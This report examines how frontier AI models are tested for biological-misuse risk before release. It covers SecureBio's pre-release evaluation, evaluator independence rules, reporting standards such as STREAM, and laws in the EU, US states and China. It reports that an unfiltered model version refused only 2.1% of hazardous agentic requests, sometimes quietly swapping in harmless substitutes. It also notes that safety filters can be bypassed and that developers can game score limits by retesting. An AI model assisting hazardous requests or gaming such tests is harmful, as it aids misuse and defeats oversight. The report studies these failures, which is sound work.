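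With the filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests in one hazardous agentic task. Earlier OpenAI models tested the same way had refused all of them. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less risky but not safe, because the advice might still work for the original request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

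Ordinary users would not have noticed the flaw, because the filters blocked the task throughout. But people can get past filters, and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. If the filters miss 3% of hazardous requests, about 2.9% of all hazardous requests succeed when the model refuses 2% of those that reach it, compared with 0.15% when it refuses 95%. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a disguised request that gets past the filters may also get past the model's refusals.

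Short outside tests are good at finding this kind of problem. It was specific, SecureBio could compare the result with earlier models, and OpenAI could fix it before launch. A test of the finished product alone would have shown perfect refusals before and after the fix. A problem that took two months to fix would have been much harder to deal with, because the final report arrived four days before the release.

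Three weeks also leaves a lot unchecked. SecureBio confirmed the fix on the same benchmark that had exposed the fault. A model that refuses all 100 requests in a test could still help with up to about 3% of similar ones, and the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of hazardous tasks. There was also no time for a trial with people, since Active Site's took eight weeks in the laboratory after more than a year of preparation. Yet three weeks is long by recent standards. SecureBio had one week with GPT-5.5 in April.

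No pre-release test can cover changes a developer makes after release. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on released models, and found that the share of hazardous prompts refused by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. The share refused by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google added or tightened a filter.

An outside evaluator also has no power over a model's release. SecureBio's pre-release test found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. It was up to OpenAI to decide whether 66% was good enough.

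### Rules for the evaluators

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments that it wrote with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups. As SecureBio applies it, the standard has five main parts:

- Evaluators get enough access and resources for the job, and say so publicly if they didn't.
- They disclose funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accept payment that depends on the result.
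- They choose the methods and control the analysis and the public write-up.
- They describe the tests, settings and model versions in enough detail for readers to interpret the results.
- They withhold hazardous information and trade secrets, and say whether the omissions affect their conclusions.

A developer can read the report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but it can't remove an unfavourable result. Under its own additional rules, SecureBio keeps some questions entirely private, forbids developers from training on any of its tests, and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't tune a model to particular questions.

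AEF-1 makes an assessment easier to judge, but it can't make a developer cooperate. If OpenAI had offered only two days of access to one version of the model, SecureBio could still have complied with the standard by saying that this wasn't enough. SecureBio also reviewed its own compliance with the standard, which it had helped to write.

Evaluators who need a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if no single payment depends on a result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. That should help with access and time, but Kalkar and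 colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests terms for such arrangements. The contract would specify the evaluators' access in advance and include a way to request more if they found something unexpected. Evaluators would rotate so that they don't get too close to the company. The paper also warns that a developer with too much control over the evaluators' notes and records could undermine their independence. Evaluators who work in the developer's office and need permission to take anything away may learn more than SecureBio did but be able to tell the public less.

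### Government testers

Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In 2024, under earlier names, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. They used benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers actively try to draw out harmful capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's list of public biology evaluations includes this test and benchmark results that the UK institute published the same year.

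Governments also buy tests from outside groups. CAISI has given SecureBio a contract for biological evaluations. SecureBio has since joined a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI, that will spend three years helping the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It will fit existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) into the Commission's system, write new ones and measure how well people do on them.

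This gives regulators good tests quickly, but it makes their evidence less independent than it looks. If OpenAI, CAISI and the Commission all reported similar VCT scores, they would have run the same test three times, and any mistake in its answer key would affect all three scores. Governments would learn more by commissioning at least one test from a group that had no part in the others.

Some of the institutes' recent publications concern methods rather than particular models. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the UK and US institutes, issued guidance on automated testing, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It describes automated tests as a practical foundation for outside evaluation, but one with particular limitations. A post from the UK AI Security Institute summarises advice from its partners. The French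 institute recommends that evaluators with limited time first decide which results would be relevant to a decision. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness about aims, methods and uncertainty, but recommends withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

Withholding the questions is sensible for weapons-related tests, but the public then has to trust the institute's description of them. Unlike the developer, a government tester is not selling the model, but it may have its own reasons to present domestic companies favourably.

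### What a developer should report

Most people will see only a developer's own account of its tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 items that this account should include when it covers a chemistry or biology benchmark. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The table shows all 28 items in their six groups, with example entries for the invented benchmark of 200 questions about failed DNA reactions.

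| Group | What the report should state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat (3 items) | The ability and threat in question; which scores would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer | "Tests help for beginners. Below 60% is strong evidence against it. See the empty-tube question." |
| Construction and grading (9 items) | Number of questions; format and scoring; how experts wrote and checked the key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. For a model grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone compared it with other graders | "200 questions with four options. A second biologist checked every answer. A program did the marking." |
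| Elicitation (3 items) | Exact model version; active safeguards and any adjustment for them; prompts, tools and effort | "Launch version, filters off, web search on, best of five prompts chosen on separate questions." |
| Model's performance (3 items) | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | "82% over ten runs, margin about 5 points. 74% without web search." |
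| Comparison (5 items) | With people: who they were, how they scored and how their test differed, what help and incentives they had. Without people: why not, and what else to compare the score with | "Twenty molecular biologists with a search engine and half an hour per question averaged 60%." |
| Interpretation (5 items) | Conclusion and its evidence; what would prove it wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down beforehand; forecast for later models; time for review before release; disagreements | "Could help beginners. A large trial showing no benefit would change our view. Two weeks' review; one adviser disagreed." |

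Each item earns one point, half a point or nothing. A developer can leave out hazardous details without losing points if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees them and confirms this in the report. All the information has to be in one document, so a human score that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count.

Some reporting items are meant to stop a developer from choosing an interpretation after seeing the result. A company that says in advance that a score of 60% would rule out a dangerous ability can't easily decide later that 70% is reassuring too.

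STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could earn every point for a badly designed benchmark by describing its flaws clearly. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Even so, a reader given all 28 items could find most of the problems that make benchmark scores misleading, such as missing human comparisons or refusals that hide a model's ability.

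### What three reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. These reports were among the most detailed available. They came out before STREAM, so none of the companies had been trying to meet it. The three researchers who applied STREAM had helped write it, but they sought the companies' comments before finalising their judgements.

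Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 items in the researchers' overall comparison, including eight in full, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. For the best-documented test in each report, OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable items, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19.

None of the reports met the other seven items. In particular, the researchers found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no specific result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the answers were simple facts or complicated plans.

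OpenAI tested o3 and the earlier o1 on the VCT in a format with one correct option per question. Both scored 59%, which suggested that virology troubleshooting had not improved. When SecureBio ran the harder multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The equal scores could have misled readers because OpenAI had disclosed its format but not how it might affect the result, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

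Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When researchers added human scores, the model beat experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The comparison probably favors the model on the VCT, because it took an easier format of the test than the virologists did.

Reporting has improved in some respects since then. OpenAI's cut-offs for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, show which scores the company would find worrying. The 2025 reports should have included this kind of information.

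### What the law requires

OpenAI invited SecureBio to test GPT-6.2 Astra, though no US state law in force in December 2026 would have required it to. The main laws on the most capable models let developers choose their biology and chemistry tests, and differ mostly in how much they let outsiders check.

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The voluntary code of practice explicitly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it names no benchmark, sets no score and leaves the risk tiers to developers.

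*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the code requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions, but that experts have reached little agreement on what these assessors should examine or how they should disclose the results. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a week with a filtered model and a month with an unfiltered one might both qualify.

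California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a policy on catastrophic risk. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists further duties, including public reports on each model's capabilities and risk assessments. Developers must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, a system card can satisfy these reporting duties, and developers can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details. System cards can leave out a lot, as the comparison of the three 2025 reports shows.

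SB 53 is deliberately modest. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls it "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that developers design the safety measures and disclose their evidence because they know the most about their models, while the state checks their claims. The evidence should then help lawmakers write better rules. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, without which the state would mostly be taking developers' claims on trust.

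New York's amended RAISE Act and a new Illinois law use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. Latham & Watkins reports that the audit requirement starts in 2028 and covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of yearly revenue.

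*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois auditor's job is to confirm that a company follows its own standards. If OpenAI's policy didn't specify how often the model should refuse with its filters off, an auditor could approve the company's compliance without noticing the flaw SecureBio found. A yearly check is also slow, given that OpenAI had GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 ready for testing or release between April and November 2026.

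China comes closest to setting a fixed score, though for safeguards rather than scientific ability. A national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025. A model must give acceptable answers to 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it guides the checks on services before their public launch. It mainly concerns unlawful or harmful content, so a model could pass without being tested on virology.

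| Rule | Names tests? | Sets a score? | Requires outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | No | No, developers define risk tiers | Yes, under specified conditions |
| California SB 53 | No | No, developers set thresholds | No, only disclosure of whether they took part |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No, developers set thresholds | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No, developers set thresholds | Yes, a yearly audit from 2028 |
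| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Kinds and numbers of questions | Yes, for safeguards | No, providers can test themselves |

Several US proposals go further. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) describes a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models directly, instead of auditing the company's paperwork. The state Senate passed it in July, but the House version of the bill doesn't include it. The two chambers have until 5 January to agree.

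In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by a licensed outside body every six months. A separate discussion draft would have CAISI license such bodies, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. This could remove the Illinois audit before it is fully under way.

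States are also deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator. In September 2026, California passed a second law, SB 813, which lets evaluators apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to hire them. Connecticut will try out up to five such organisations. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the evaluator examined. They are right, so approval of one GPT model should not carry over to the next.

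### Risks that popular benchmarks miss

The benchmarks that developers already report may not be enough to meet the EU's rules. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked how well six general benchmarks cover the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU code, using a language model to label all 194,955 questions. Only 17 questions, fewer than one in 11,000, concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

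The study covers only six benchmarks, so it does not show that nobody tests for these risks. The researchers left out specialist biology tests, although their own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used SecureBio's. WMDP alone has 1,273 biology questions, about 75 times the 17 that the study counted. One of the six benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, deliberately excludes questions about weapons of mass destruction, so its count of zero is expected. *Measurement Without Validity*, the paper on agentic scoring, repeats the result as if it covered every public benchmark, a much broader claim than the evidence supports.

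The figure of 17 is also uncertain. Prandi and colleagues compared the model's labels with experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions and found substantial agreement overall. But if only 17 questions in the whole collection were relevant, the sample probably contained none of them, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of how well the model recognises questions on biological weapons.

A high or low average score on popular general benchmarks is no evidence about the risk of biological misuse, so a developer that submits only those scores has not assessed that risk. A law can address this gap without naming a specific test by requiring separate evidence for each risk it lists.

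### Fixed limits or duties to explain

With a fixed legal limit, developers know in advance what the law requires, regulators can compare companies, and nobody can weaken the standard just before a launch. Under the current state laws, by contrast, a company with a vague policy may find it easier to comply than one that made precise promises.

A legal limit based on a benchmark score depends on how the test is run and can become outdated as models improve. If lawmakers had required special safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on the VCT, o3 would have been over the limit in 2025 at 59% in one format and under it at 44% in the other. The law would have to specify the format, the prompts, the tools and the treatment of refusals, and some of those details would soon be out of date. A limit at the virologists' average of about 22% would have applied to leading models since early 2024 and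 would no longer distinguish between them. Legislatures can't easily keep up with these changes. OpenAI has released both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra while the Massachusetts provision has been waiting in committee.

A legal limit also gives developers more reason to influence the score. Ulurmak and Kurban connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Developers can lower a misuse score through weak elicitation. Where the law sets a minimum score, they can repeat the test until the model passes. If a model's true rate of acceptable answers is 89%, it has roughly a one in six chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions. Five attempts, each on a new sample, would raise the chance of passing at least once to about 60%.

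These problems are worst for capability tests. A fixed limit makes more sense for safeguard tests, where saturation means that models refuse what they should. But there must be two limits, as in the Chinese standard, one for refusing dangerous prompts and one for answering harmless ones, or developers could pass by refusing everything. If limits like China's had been applied to BioTIER in 2026, two models would have failed for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of harmless prompts but refused too few dangerous ones. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of dangerous prompts but answered only 37% of harmless ones.

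For capabilities, a duty to evaluate and explain seems better. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues generally that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a duty to explain is weak if the developer chooses the test, the cut-off and the evaluator. Lawmakers could require a developer to publish its cut-off before running the test, report the 28 STREAM items, and give an outside evaluator a minimum period of access to an unfiltered version of the model. They could set these requirements without predicting which virology score will matter in 2028.

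Lawmakers could also set numerical minimums for measurement quality. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It suggests 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides a release or supports a claim of legal compliance. These minimums wouldn't become obsolete each time models improved. The questions themselves would still need checking, because graders can agree perfectly while using a wrong answer key.
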